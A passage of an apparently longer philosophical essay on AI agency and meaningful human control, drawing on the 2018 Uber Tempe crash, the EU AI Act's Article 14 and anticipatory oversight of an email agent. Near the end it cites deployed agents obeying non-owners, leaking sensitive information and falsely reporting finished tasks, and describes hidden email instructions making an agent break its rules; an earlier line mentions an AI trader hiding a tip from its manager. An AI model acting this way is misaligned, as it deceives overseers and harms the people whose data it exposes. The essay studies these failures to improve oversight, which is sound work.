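Anscombe also imagined a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the detective has written "butter" and the man has bought margarine, the detective should correct his list. But if butter was on the man's own list, the mistake is in what he bought. Anscombe called an agent's knowledge of their own action "practical knowledge" and thought that, like the shopper's list, it guides the action instead of recording it.

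When Lindsey asks Claude whether it meant to say "bread", Claude is in the detective's position because it compares a word already in the conversation with an internal record of what came before. Inspecting one's own states is still a kind of observation, so using an internal record does not make the comparison practical knowledge.

Claude's planned rhyme is a better candidate. Claude's representation of "fight" helped produce the line that ended with that word, as a shopper's list helps determine what he buys. But Claude would also have to know what it was going to write. Researchers could stop Claude after the first line, ask how the next one will end, and change the plan inside the model to see whether the answer and the poem change together. Even then, a sceptic could say that Claude had only read its plan and predicted the result.

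Anscombe's standard may be too strict for people as well. Donald Davidson described a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies at once. He doesn't know whether the tenth is coming out, but if it is, he is making it intentionally. If Davidson is right, a model could also do something intentionally without knowing it.

### Recognising a reply and standing by it

Recognising words as one's own is different from being committed to them. Someone can recognise her handwriting in an old diary and reject every word of it. She can also sign a letter that her secretary wrote and be as bound by it as if she had written it.

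Wang and colleagues measured something close to this difference. They asked whether a model's text was its own, and also recorded whether the model resisted the insertion by moving away from the option that the inserted text favoured. In 32 to 40 per cent of trials, Opus 4.5 either disowned the text without resisting it or resisted it without disowning it. When they inserted the opening of its answer, it went along with the text and later disowned it 28 per cent of the time. When they inserted a complete earlier reply, 28 per cent of the time it accepted the reply as its own but moved away from the option the reply favoured.

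A model that goes along with a text and later disowns it may still be consistent. The question about authorship came at the end, and the model may not have registered the insertion until then. In a separate test, models that only had to continue a conversation almost never remarked on a reply that someone had replaced.

It is harder to reconcile accepting a reply with abandoning it. If a friend recommends blockbuster games and then recommends indie games, we expect her to say what changed her mind. The researchers counted only Opus 4.5's final position, so it may sometimes have given such an explanation. But even when it accepted the earlier reply as its own, it did not reliably stick to it.

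Resistance could instead reflect commitment to the model's usual choice. The odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32.4 times higher, depending on the model, when the inserted text opposed that choice than when it supported it. But a stable tendency to prefer indie games, like a ball's tendency to roll back to the bottom of a bowl, would produce the same result without any commitment.

The experiments therefore give some support to the weaker form of the endorsement test, which requires only recognition. Some Claude models can sometimes tell that a word was not theirs, partly by consulting an earlier state. The experiments give much less support to the stronger form. Frankfurt's identification requires a person to want to be moved by the desire that moves her, whereas Lindsey asked only whether the model had meant to say a word. Fischer and Ravizza would not accept a model's claim that it meant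 to say "bread" if a researcher had produced that claim by injection, because they require a person's view of herself as the agent to rest on suitable evidence.

Commitment in Keshet's sense also requires more than recognition. Researchers could test for it by having a model make a promise in one conversation and inserting the same promise into another. If the model kept the promise it had made more often than the inserted one, even when doing so went against its usual preference, that would be evidence that making the promise affected its behaviour.

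## A test car and its safety driver: what meaningful human control requires

Fischer and Ravizza developed their theory to explain when people control their own actions. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapted it to explain when people control a machine. Eighteen days after the paper appeared, a self-driving test car killed a woman in Arizona while its safety driver sat at the wheel with full power to stop the car.

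The woman was Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. KPBS (2019) reported that she was walking her bicycle across a street in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo that the ride-hailing company Uber had fitted with experimental driving software. The safety driver's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, which she could do at any moment by braking, steering or accelerating.

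### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's own data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at 44 miles an hour when it first detected Herzberg, about 350 feet away.

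| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Moving along the next lane and not moving by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
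| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the software planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, too late to steer round; a one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ended; an alarm sounded and the software planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The safety driver took the wheel, at 39 miles an hour |

Whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded its record of where the object had been, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was crossing the road. It also had no built-in assumption that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. It never consistently classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. If it had, it could have predicted from her movement that she would cross.

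Uber built in the one-second delay deliberately, saying it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When avoiding a collision would take very hard or abrupt braking, the software waited for a second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It did not alert her when the delay began. If the permitted braking could still prevent the collision after that second, the software applied it. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, because the engineers had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

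The Volvo's own emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

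### The driver and her employer

During the journey, the driver's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time.

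Uber prohibited drivers from using phones and had installed cameras facing them. But supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. In the year before the crash, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of this driver, who had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode.

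Until about five months earlier, each car had also carried a second person, who took notes on how the software behaved. Uber then gave the driver a tablet that made note-taking simpler and removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars. General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It also cited research on automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that seldom fails. Supervisors are more likely to miss a failure when the machine is more reliable.

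The NTSB does not assign blame, and the courts dealt only with the driver. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, and in 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

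### Why a hand on the wheel is not enough

The driver may have lacked control of the car, rather than having control and failing to use it. Arizona's rules seemed to assume that a person inside a test car would be in control of it. From March 2018, a company that tested cars with nobody inside had to state in writing that certain safety conditions were met, but a company that put a person inside did not.

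Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that meaningful human control requires more than a person's presence. They were writing mainly about autonomous weapons, the subject for which campaigners had introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is part of the process, but may have too little information to decide anything. Even someone whose deliberate acts affect the outcome may not understand what the machine can do, or may be psychologically unable to respond in time. The law also sets a higher standard for criminal responsibility than for paying compensation. Holding someone legally responsible who lacked the relevant knowledge and capacity may be both unfair and difficult to enforce.

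For a better standard, they turn to compatibilism. If responsibility required a special power to escape ordinary causes, a person might lose it as soon as she handed a decision to a machine, since no machine has such a power. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore take guidance control, which requires a person to act from a reasons-responsive mechanism of her own, and extend it to a system that may include several people, a machine and its surroundings. They propose two necessary conditions:

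1. Tracking: the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment.
2. Tracing: it must always be possible to trace the outcome of the system's operations back to at least one person involved in designing or operating it.

In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (2019), Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that tracing requires that person to understand what the system can do and to appreciate her own moral responsibility for what it does. They treat both conditions as matters of degree, so a designer can ask how far a system meets them.

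Tracking is a claim about what would happen if things were different. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare it to a thermometer, in which the mercury moves with the temperature but stays put when only the humidity changes. Applied to the reason to brake for a pedestrian, it requires two statements to be true:

- If there were a good reason to brake, the car would brake.
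- If there were no good reason to brake, the car would not brake.

List's test for a difference-making cause has the same form. Uber's engineers introduced the one-second delay to keep the second statement true, by stopping the car from braking hard for hazards that were not there. But the delay made the first statement less reliable, and in Tempe there was a good reason to brake.

### Who was in control in Tempe?

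The driver presumably did not want to hit anyone, and the brakes would have responded to her foot immediately. But in such an emergency, the car could respond to her wish to avoid a collision only if she acted on it, and for most of the last six seconds she was looking elsewhere. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio count people as parts of the system, so a driver's failure to respond to the road is a failure of tracking.

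The engineers wanted the car to avoid both people and false alarms. In the final second before the alarm, the car's behaviour served the second aim at the expense of the first. The software also failed to track a relevant fact about its environment: people cross roads wherever they like. People at Uber knew this, because drivers trained with motorised dummies that imitated pedestrians and reported meeting jaywalkers on ordinary test runs.

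The company's rule against phones shows that it wanted attentive drivers. But drivers could break the rule for months without anyone noticing, so their behaviour depended only weakly on what the company wanted. The company's wish to test more cars did, however, affect how many people were in each car.

The result for tracing is less obvious. The driver knew that preventing a collision was her job, and the NTSB ruled out poor knowledge of the system as a factor. This suggests she was the person tracing requires, but she may have misjudged her own ability to supervise the system, a mistake that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio consider as important as misjudging the car. After 73 uneventful trips, she may have thought she could look away for a few seconds and still take over in time.

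The engineers knew about the delay, but they relied on the driver to deal with emergencies. We don't know how each of them saw their responsibility. Uber's managers had the authority to add a second person or check the recordings, but the NTSB concluded that the company had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency. It had no manager whose only job was safety. So knowledge of the software, knowledge of how people behave when they supervise it, and responsibility for the result were divided among several people. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warn about a similar division when a manufacturer knows a car's limits but uses the terms and conditions to get drivers to accept responsibility for accidents.

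The driver pleaded guilty to her own conduct, which she did control. She could have put the phone away, and she deserves blame for watching a show when another person's life depended on her attention. But her plea does not show that she had meaningful control over the car. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system. The driver had authority over the brakes, but no say in the one-second delay, the loss of the Volvo's emergency braking or the removal of her colleague. Her conviction does not settle who should answer for those decisions.

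### Braking now and arriving safely

Even an attentive driver who could brake in time might lack control in another respect. The psychologist John Michon distinguished three levels of driving: planning a journey, carrying out manoeuvres such as overtaking, and operating the steering and pedals. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that control is too easy to achieve if responding to a person at any of these levels counts as control. When it crashed, the Uber car was following its planned route and had begun to slow for a right turn at the next junction.

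They propose instead to arrange human reasons by how closely they bear on what the system is doing. A proximal reason concerns a single act at about the time it happens, such as a reason to brake now. A distal reason, such as a plan, a value or a social norm, is broader and more remote, and usually bears on many acts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes their example of a car that merges, slows and yields at the right moments, yet does not respond to its driver's plan to arrive home safely rather than quickly. The journey as a whole is more hurried than she wanted, even though each manoeuvre might be defensible.

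In Tempe, by contrast, the car was keeping to a plan for the journey but failed to respond to a person in the road. The Uber car needed better detection and braking, whereas a car that hurries needs some way to take its driver's broader aims into account. One way is to build a distal reason into the limits on proximal ones, as in SINTEF's example of updating a vehicle to be extra cautious, with a low maximum speed and more distance from other traffic. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it restricted its cars to 25 miles an hour.

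Distal reasons can belong to people other than the driver. Traffic laws and road signs reflect the intentions of lawmakers and planners, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio want a car to respond to those intentions too. People can therefore have some control over a car without being near it.

### How better reasoning can mean more control

On the tracking condition, control consists partly in the machine's responding to human reasons. A machine that recognises more of those reasons can therefore be under greater control, even if people intervene less often. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say explicitly that their approach allows more autonomy to go together with more human control. This contradicts the assumption, which people often make, that control is a fixed quantity and that human overseers lose control over whatever a machine decides for itself.

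Uber's revised software is a modest example. After the crash, engineers changed it to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They also removed the one-second delay and let the software brake hard even when this could only reduce the force of an impact. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran the simulation itself, on an accident its engineers already knew about. Still, the new software relied less on the driver and came closer to doing what the driver, the engineers and Herzberg would all have wanted.

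Taxis work similarly. Suppose a woman tells her driver that she has to catch a train but feels carsick. A good driver takes the smoother road if there is time and the faster one if there isn't, without asking her at every junction. She has more control over her journey with him than with a driver who obeys "turn left" and "turn right" perfectly but understands nothing else.

This argument does not depend on whether the machine's reasoning is its own in every sense. Tracking requires something like responsiveness to the relevant human reasons, regardless of where the machine's aims came from or whether the machine endorses them. Keshet could therefore deny that a car means anything by its calculations and still agree that it tracks a reason to brake. Tracking might even be harder to achieve if the machine had an aim of its own and followed it when it conflicted with what people wanted.

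A car that seldom needs help, however, gives its driver more reason to trust it and less practice in taking over. Better software can improve tracking in ordinary traffic and still leave nobody ready for the rare case it gets wrong. An engineer who improves the software therefore also has to reconsider the driver's role. Uber did this by bringing back the second person and installing cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away.

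### A car that serves a thief

Suppose a far more capable car can work out what its user is trying to do from a few words. A thief steals it and asks it to help him follow a woman home without being noticed. The car chooses quiet streets, keeps its distance and adjusts when he changes his mind. It responds well to his reasons. The thief also understands what the car can do and knows that he would be to blame for the result.

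This car would satisfy both tracking and tracing if tracking allowed any human's reasons and tracing allowed any human being. Its more capable reasoning has increased the wrong person's control and made the car more dangerous. Shkolnikov's trader Alpha raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because hiding the tip served whoever had written its instructions at the expense of Amy, the manager it reported to.

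Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that their condition concerns the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy the system. The thief is neither the car's designer nor its rightful user, and his purpose is not a moral reason to help him. This reply gives the right answer about the car, but it depends heavily on what counts as "relevant". Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty when they ask how designers are supposed to identify the relevant person in a given situation. Part of their answer is to specify in advance both the situations in which a system can operate and those in which it ought to. For example, a hammer can serve as a weapon, but people shouldn't use it as one.

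Baum and colleagues suggest looking at roles. A person who supervises students has reasons to make time for them because she is their supervisor, whether or not she feels like it. In the case of a car, roles would explain why an engineer's reasons about braking and a passenger's reasons about the destination count and a thief's do not. But roles can conflict. An engineer may also be an employee whose manager wants more cars on the road, and her role as an employee does not determine how much risk she may impose on strangers.

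Herzberg had no role in Uber's system, although she had more at stake than anyone in it. An account that considered only designers and users might leave her out, but other people's roles can include duties to her. Arizona law requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any roadway, even one crossing illegally. On this view, a car that tracks the reasons belonging to a driver's role must also respond to pedestrians.

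### What people want and what they have reason to want

The safety driver apparently wanted to watch her show. Suppose the car had detected this and silenced its alarms to avoid disturbing her. The car would have been responding to a reason she actually acted on, but this would not have put it under better control.

Cases like this support the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp's argument in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) that a system must track normative reasons. A motivating reason is a consideration that someone takes herself to be acting on, whereas a normative reason actually counts in favour of an act, whether or not she acts on it. The driver had a normative reason to watch the road.

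Veluwenkamp raises a problem for this view. According to many versions of consequentialism, normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning they are reasons for everyone. Everyone would then have the same reason to stop a car that is about to kill Herzberg. If the car responds to that reason, we cannot say that it is tracking the driver's reason or the engineer's in particular. So tracking would not help to show who is responsible, though its supporters want it to.

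Baum and colleagues answer that even if a reason ultimately applies to everybody, a particular person may have it through her role. They accept that this limits their account to cases where someone has a suitable role. A supporter of meaningful human control could also concede that tracking does not identify the responsible person, and rely on tracing for that. This seems reasonable, since tracing already involves finding someone who understands the system and can answer for it. But according to Veluwenkamp, supporters claim that tracking does identify the responsible person, and they would have to give up that claim.

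A different worry is that a car could respond to normative reasons without being under anybody's control. Imagine a car that always does what is morally best, and would do the same even if its owner, its makers and the public all wanted something else. People would have no control over it. If tracking is to be part of human control, the car's behaviour has to depend on people in some way. For instance, they might decide which normative reasons it should follow and be able to correct it when they think it has weighed them badly, although this means they could sometimes make its behaviour worse.

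### When nobody understands the model

A system that learned its behaviour from data may be unable to meet the tracing condition. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note that even a programmer may find such a system's decisions hard to explain or predict. Nobody can say what most of a large language model's weights do. If tracing requires complete technical understanding, no large language model is under meaningful human control.

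But tracing, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe it, requires someone to understand what the system can do. A rider can know that her horse bolts at loud noises without knowing any neurology. Likewise, no one needed to explain every calculation in Uber's software to foresee the danger in Tempe. The engineers had chosen the delay, and they could have known that the software did not account for jaywalkers.

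This reply is weaker for systems that behave unpredictably in new circumstances. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, which may have made people more confident in them but did not prepare them for Herzberg. Language models can also change in ways that ordinary use doesn't reveal, as Gemma's preferences did when it played a different persona. The experiments that swapped "spider" for "ant" give researchers some insight into how a model reaches an answer, but they fall far short of letting a supervisor predict what it will do on an unfamiliar task.

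A manager who approves such a system knowing that nobody understands it meets only half of the tracing condition. She appreciates her responsibility but does not understand what the system can do. Since nobody else understands it either, the system is not under meaningful human control, even if she deserves blame for any harm it causes and is ready to accept it. That is a reason to confine the system to tasks where somebody can predict its failures well enough to prevent or repair the damage.

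## European law on human oversight, applied to an email agent

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires companies to design some AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

Human oversight is difficult when a system takes many small actions without waiting for approval. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages the work email of a woman who leads a research group. It handles dozens of items an hour, sorting her messages, writing routine replies, arranging meetings, declining unimportant requests and passing on whatever needs her attention. Her correspondents include students, collaborators and journalists, and some messages contain confidential work.

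### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under the EU laws in Annex I of the Act, such as those on medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes selecting job applicants and marking exams.

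In the Act's terms, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation or person that uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable its overseers to do five things, so far as this is appropriate and proportionate:

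- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene, or bring the system safely to a halt with a stop button or something similar

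The article adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer may act on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of any high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

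Article 14's requirements don't depend on whether the machine reasons for itself. The Act's definition of an AI system refers to "varying levels of autonomy" and "explicit or implicit objectives", but it makes no difference where the objectives came from or whether the system endorses them. Autonomy matters only because a more autonomous system may need more oversight. List and Keshet could therefore disagree about whether the email agent has free will and still agree about what Article 14 requires.

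### When the duties begin

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of the duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new dates. Lawmakers explained that the technical standards and the national bodies that would assess compliance were behind schedule. They left the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

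A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030 in any case. If a company replaces the language model inside an agent, a regulator will have to decide whether that changes the design significantly.

### Would Article 14 cover the email agent?

An agent that only handles ordinary correspondence is probably not high-risk. It might be if the group leader also has it sort applications for a research post, because selecting job applicants is one of the uses listed in Annex III.

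Whether an email agent counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which includes the uses its provider describes in advertising and instructions. Under the draft guidelines, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft applies the same principle to agents that carry out linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

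If the provider really excluded recruitment, the group leader could take on the provider's legal duties by using the agent to recruit, because she would have changed its purpose. But a student who loses her supervision because of the agent is no better off if the agent is not high-risk, so the question of how to oversee it well arises either way.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Article 14 requires human oversight to be effective but does not define "effective". In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

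| Condition | What the overseer needs | Closest legal provision | How overseeing the email agent could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to change what the system does or what results from it | Article 14(4)(d) and (e); authority under Article 26 | She stops the agent, but a confidential manuscript is already in a stranger's inbox |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to reduce it | Article 14(4)(a) and (c); competence under Article 26 | The agent's daily summary omits attachments, so she doesn't know that it sent the manuscript |
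| Self-control | The ability to decide on an action and carry it out | Article 14(4)(d) and (e), and partly (b) | After 300 harmless messages her mind wanders, and she approves the next one unread |
| Fitting intentions | The aim of reducing risk, with proper regard for other people's interests | Little direct equivalent | She likes having an empty diary, so she lets the agent turn students away |

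According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are together enough for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also wants to do the job properly. They take their notion of self-control from Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control.

The law barely addresses that last requirement because it regulates conduct, not motives. Heavy fines give companies a reason to comply, but they don't remove conflicts of interest. In one example, an HR manager has to invite the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfairness in the software that ranks them. If she can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting candidates who look weaker, her two jobs conflict. Holding overseers to account can also backfire, because someone who has to write a report whenever she overrides the system may decide not to.

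The conditions also show a gap in Article 14(4), which mentions the system's output but not its input. A reply that declines a meeting may look sensible to an overseer who hasn't seen the student's desperate email.

### How often do people catch the errors?

An overseer with good intentions and a working stop button must still notice when something is wrong. Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence on how well people do this as mixed. People often accept a machine's mistakes and sometimes override it when it is right.

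Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the first problem in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories of cancer risk, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7 per cent of the time and the most experienced 82.3 per cent. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 19.8 and 45.5 per cent.

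The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, so the radiologists had many chances to learn not to trust them. An overseer whose agent makes a mistake in only one of every hundred messages may grow complacent, as the safety driver in Tempe may have done, and be less alert than the radiologists.

People can oversee a system better when they have information of their own. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who screened calls about possible child abuse using a computer-generated risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when a technical fault had made the score wrong. They had heard the caller's report as well as seeing the score, whereas someone who glances at an agent's reply may have nothing to compare it with.

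Practice on planted errors can make overseers better at spotting real ones. Forming their own judgment before seeing the machine's answer can also help. But if the group leader had to work out her own reply to every message before reading the agent's, the agent would save her little work.

### Four hours of reading

Suppose the agent handles 480 messages a day and the group leader needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take

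480 × 30 seconds = 14,400 seconds = 4 hours

If 1 per cent of the agent's replies are harmful, there are 4.8 harmful ones on an average day. She could instead check a random 5 per cent, which is 24 messages and takes only 12 minutes. But on average she would then meet

0.05 × 4.8 = 0.24

harmful messages a day, or about one every four days. She would miss the other 95 per cent even if she recognised every harmful message she read.

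Choosing which messages to read would help. If a filter picked out 24 messages that included half of the harmful ones, she would see 2.4 harmful messages a day in the same 12 minutes. Sterz and colleagues recommend this kind of preselection, but somebody has to decide in advance what the filter should look for.

Some harms are visible only across many messages. Baum and colleagues imagine that the agent always has a good reason for declining a meeting, such as a full diary. But students tend to ask at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have taken the free times, so over a week the agent declines a larger share of requests from students than from other people. Suppose it declines 6 of 10 requests from students (60 per cent) and 6 of 30 from everyone else (20 per cent). Each of the 12 refusals looks reasonable, but the group leader considers supervising students part of her job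 and would be dismayed to learn of the pattern.

Baum and colleagues conclude that reactive oversight, in which a person intervenes after seeing what a system is doing, cannot be enough for agents like this one. The group leader gains little from having an agent if she has to approve every action, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she finds out after the students have lost their meetings.

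### Deciding before the agent acts

Their alternative is anticipatory oversight, in which people decide before the agent starts on what terms it may act. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of automated systems, in which a human supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result. When a machine acts too often for anyone to monitor it closely, more of the supervisor's work has to happen before and after it acts.

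Managers already delegate to people this way, setting goals and limits and later reviewing the results. But a human secretary also learns a great deal from training and conversation, and her employer can ask whether she understands why students matter and correct her if she doesn't. With an agent, the user has no reliable equivalent, so she has to write down the broader aims and commitments (the distal reasons) that she would expect a good secretary to absorb.

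Baum and colleagues call the result a normative agenda. It contains purposes, limits on what the agent may do, considerations to weigh when the limits don't settle a case, and conditions for handing a decision back to a person. A short agenda for the email agent might look like this:

- Purposes: Answer routine messages within one working day. If a quick answer might be inaccurate, take longer.
- Limits: Accept meetings only at free times between 9 and 5. Send unpublished work only to its authors. Never accept or reject a job applicant.
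- Considerations: Supervising students is a central part of my job, so their requests normally outrank press interviews, even at short notice. Unpublished work belongs to everyone who wrote it.
- Escalation: Ask me about any message that mentions illness, a complaint or legal action. Ask me when two considerations conflict and neither clearly wins. If you have declined two students in a week, ask before you decline a third.

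With this agenda, the agent would decline at most two students a week without asking the group leader. The group leader would hear about the problem on the third request, before the pattern had developed.

She does not have to invent the whole agenda, because much of it follows from her roles. For example, the university's confidentiality rules already bind her as an employee. But if a student needs urgent help on the day a report is due to the group's funder, the agent may choose between two of her roles before she notices that she has to.

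Writing an agenda doesn't ensure the agent will follow it. A developer can train or instruct the model to respond to it, which Baum and colleagues call alignment. A developer can also build limits into the agent's own software (internal containment) or into the systems around it (external containment). For instance, the university's mail server could block any email that sends a file from the manuscripts folder to an address that isn't on a list of authors. The block would work even if the model misunderstood the rule or somebody tricked the model.

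After the agent has acted, the group leader inspects the results and revises the agenda. This can bring out commitments she never thought to write down. She might discover that the agent had sent the same manuscript to six people, each of whom had a plausible reason to see it. She could test a new rule on simulated messages before the next round. Some checks might be daily and others monthly, and a new job or funder might require a thorough revision. Baum and colleagues describe the process as a spiral of specification, action and inspection, because each round starts from a better agenda than the last.

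The technology has to support all of this. The agenda must allow for reasons and exceptions as well as fixed rules. The records must be short and plain enough for a busy person to read. Her changes must take effect quickly, without the developer having to retrain the model.

### Is this oversight in the legal sense?

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system while it is in use. Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight fits this requirement because the agent works in repeated rounds, and the user specifies and inspects while the system is in use. They match readable records to provision (a), on monitoring, and an agenda that expresses reasons to (c), on interpreting output. They match quick revision and containment to (d) and (e), on overriding and stopping the system. Anticipatory oversight therefore still needs a stop button, and the agenda's escalation conditions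 help determine when a person steps in.

They do not match anything to provision (b), on automation bias. This omission is significant because inspection exposes the group leader to the same bias. If the agent writes a fluent justification for every refusal, she may stop looking for bad ones after reading ten good ones. Counting refusals by type of correspondent would give her evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account.

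The Act requires the provider to supply a system that people can oversee, and the deployer to assign competent people to oversee it. Writing the agenda seems to be the deployer's job. However, a deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on a provider's duties, and it is not yet clear whether writing a detailed agenda could count as a substantial modification.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

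Suppose a criminal takes over a co-author's email account and asks for the latest draft. The agent checks that the address belongs to one of the authors and sends the draft. The group leader had written a sensible agenda and inspected the records every week, and nothing like this had happened before. She isn't to blame, but the other authors may feel she owes them an explanation.

Baum and colleagues agree, and base their view on what Kiener, one of the four, calls strict moral answerability. Someone who is answerable owes certain people a justification if they ask for one. Answerability is strict when it does not depend on fault, just as some legal offences require no bad intention or negligence. In this case, the co-authors are entitled to ask the group leader for a justification because protecting their unpublished work is part of the leader's role.

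She might justify herself by showing that her precautions were right, or admit that the agenda had a gap but offer an excuse, such as that she could not reasonably have known about it. She might also deny that her agent sent the draft, argue that the harm was outside her responsibilities, or simply apologise. She becomes open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

The philosopher David Shoemaker has argued that a person is answerable for what she did only if she had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against it. The group leader had no such opportunity, because she did not know about the message. Kiener replies that an earlier opportunity is enough. The group leader had the chance to take precautions against leaks in general, and taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against a leak.

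Explaining the accident is part of her responsibility and not just a courtesy. The co-authors want to know why she trusted an agent with their work and whether her precautions were good enough. The university's computer staff might explain what happened better than she could, but only she can justify those decisions, because she made them.

Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, an overseer who doesn't know what her agent is doing is not morally responsible for preventing the harm, so she might prefer not to know. Strict answerability also closes this loophole, because she would still owe an explanation, and not having checked would be a poor one.

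### Four ways to fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures, according to where in the process something goes wrong:

- Specification: The agenda doesn't mention students, so the agent treats their requests like any others. The group leader has to answer for this.
- Translation: She writes that students have priority, but the software turns this into a search for the word "student" and overlooks those who don't use it. The provider has to answer.
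- Compliance: The software represents the rule correctly, but an email with hidden instructions gets the agent to break it. The provider has to answer here too.
- Inspection: The records show that the agent turned away six students, and nobody reads them. The group leader has to answer, unless the provider made the records unreadable.

As evidence that compliance failures occur, Baum and colleagues cite tests in which Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) documented eleven kinds of failure in deployed agents. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, or reported that they had finished a task when they had not. An overseer who relied on such reports would not have checked what the agent actually did.

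More than one person may have to answer for the same harm. If hidden instructions cause a leak, the provider has to explain the weakness in its software, and the group leader has to explain why she let the agent handle manuscripts. Baum and colleagues stress that one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's, so each owes a full answer. They treat who should pay compensation as a separate question.

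### Luck, theatre and new situations

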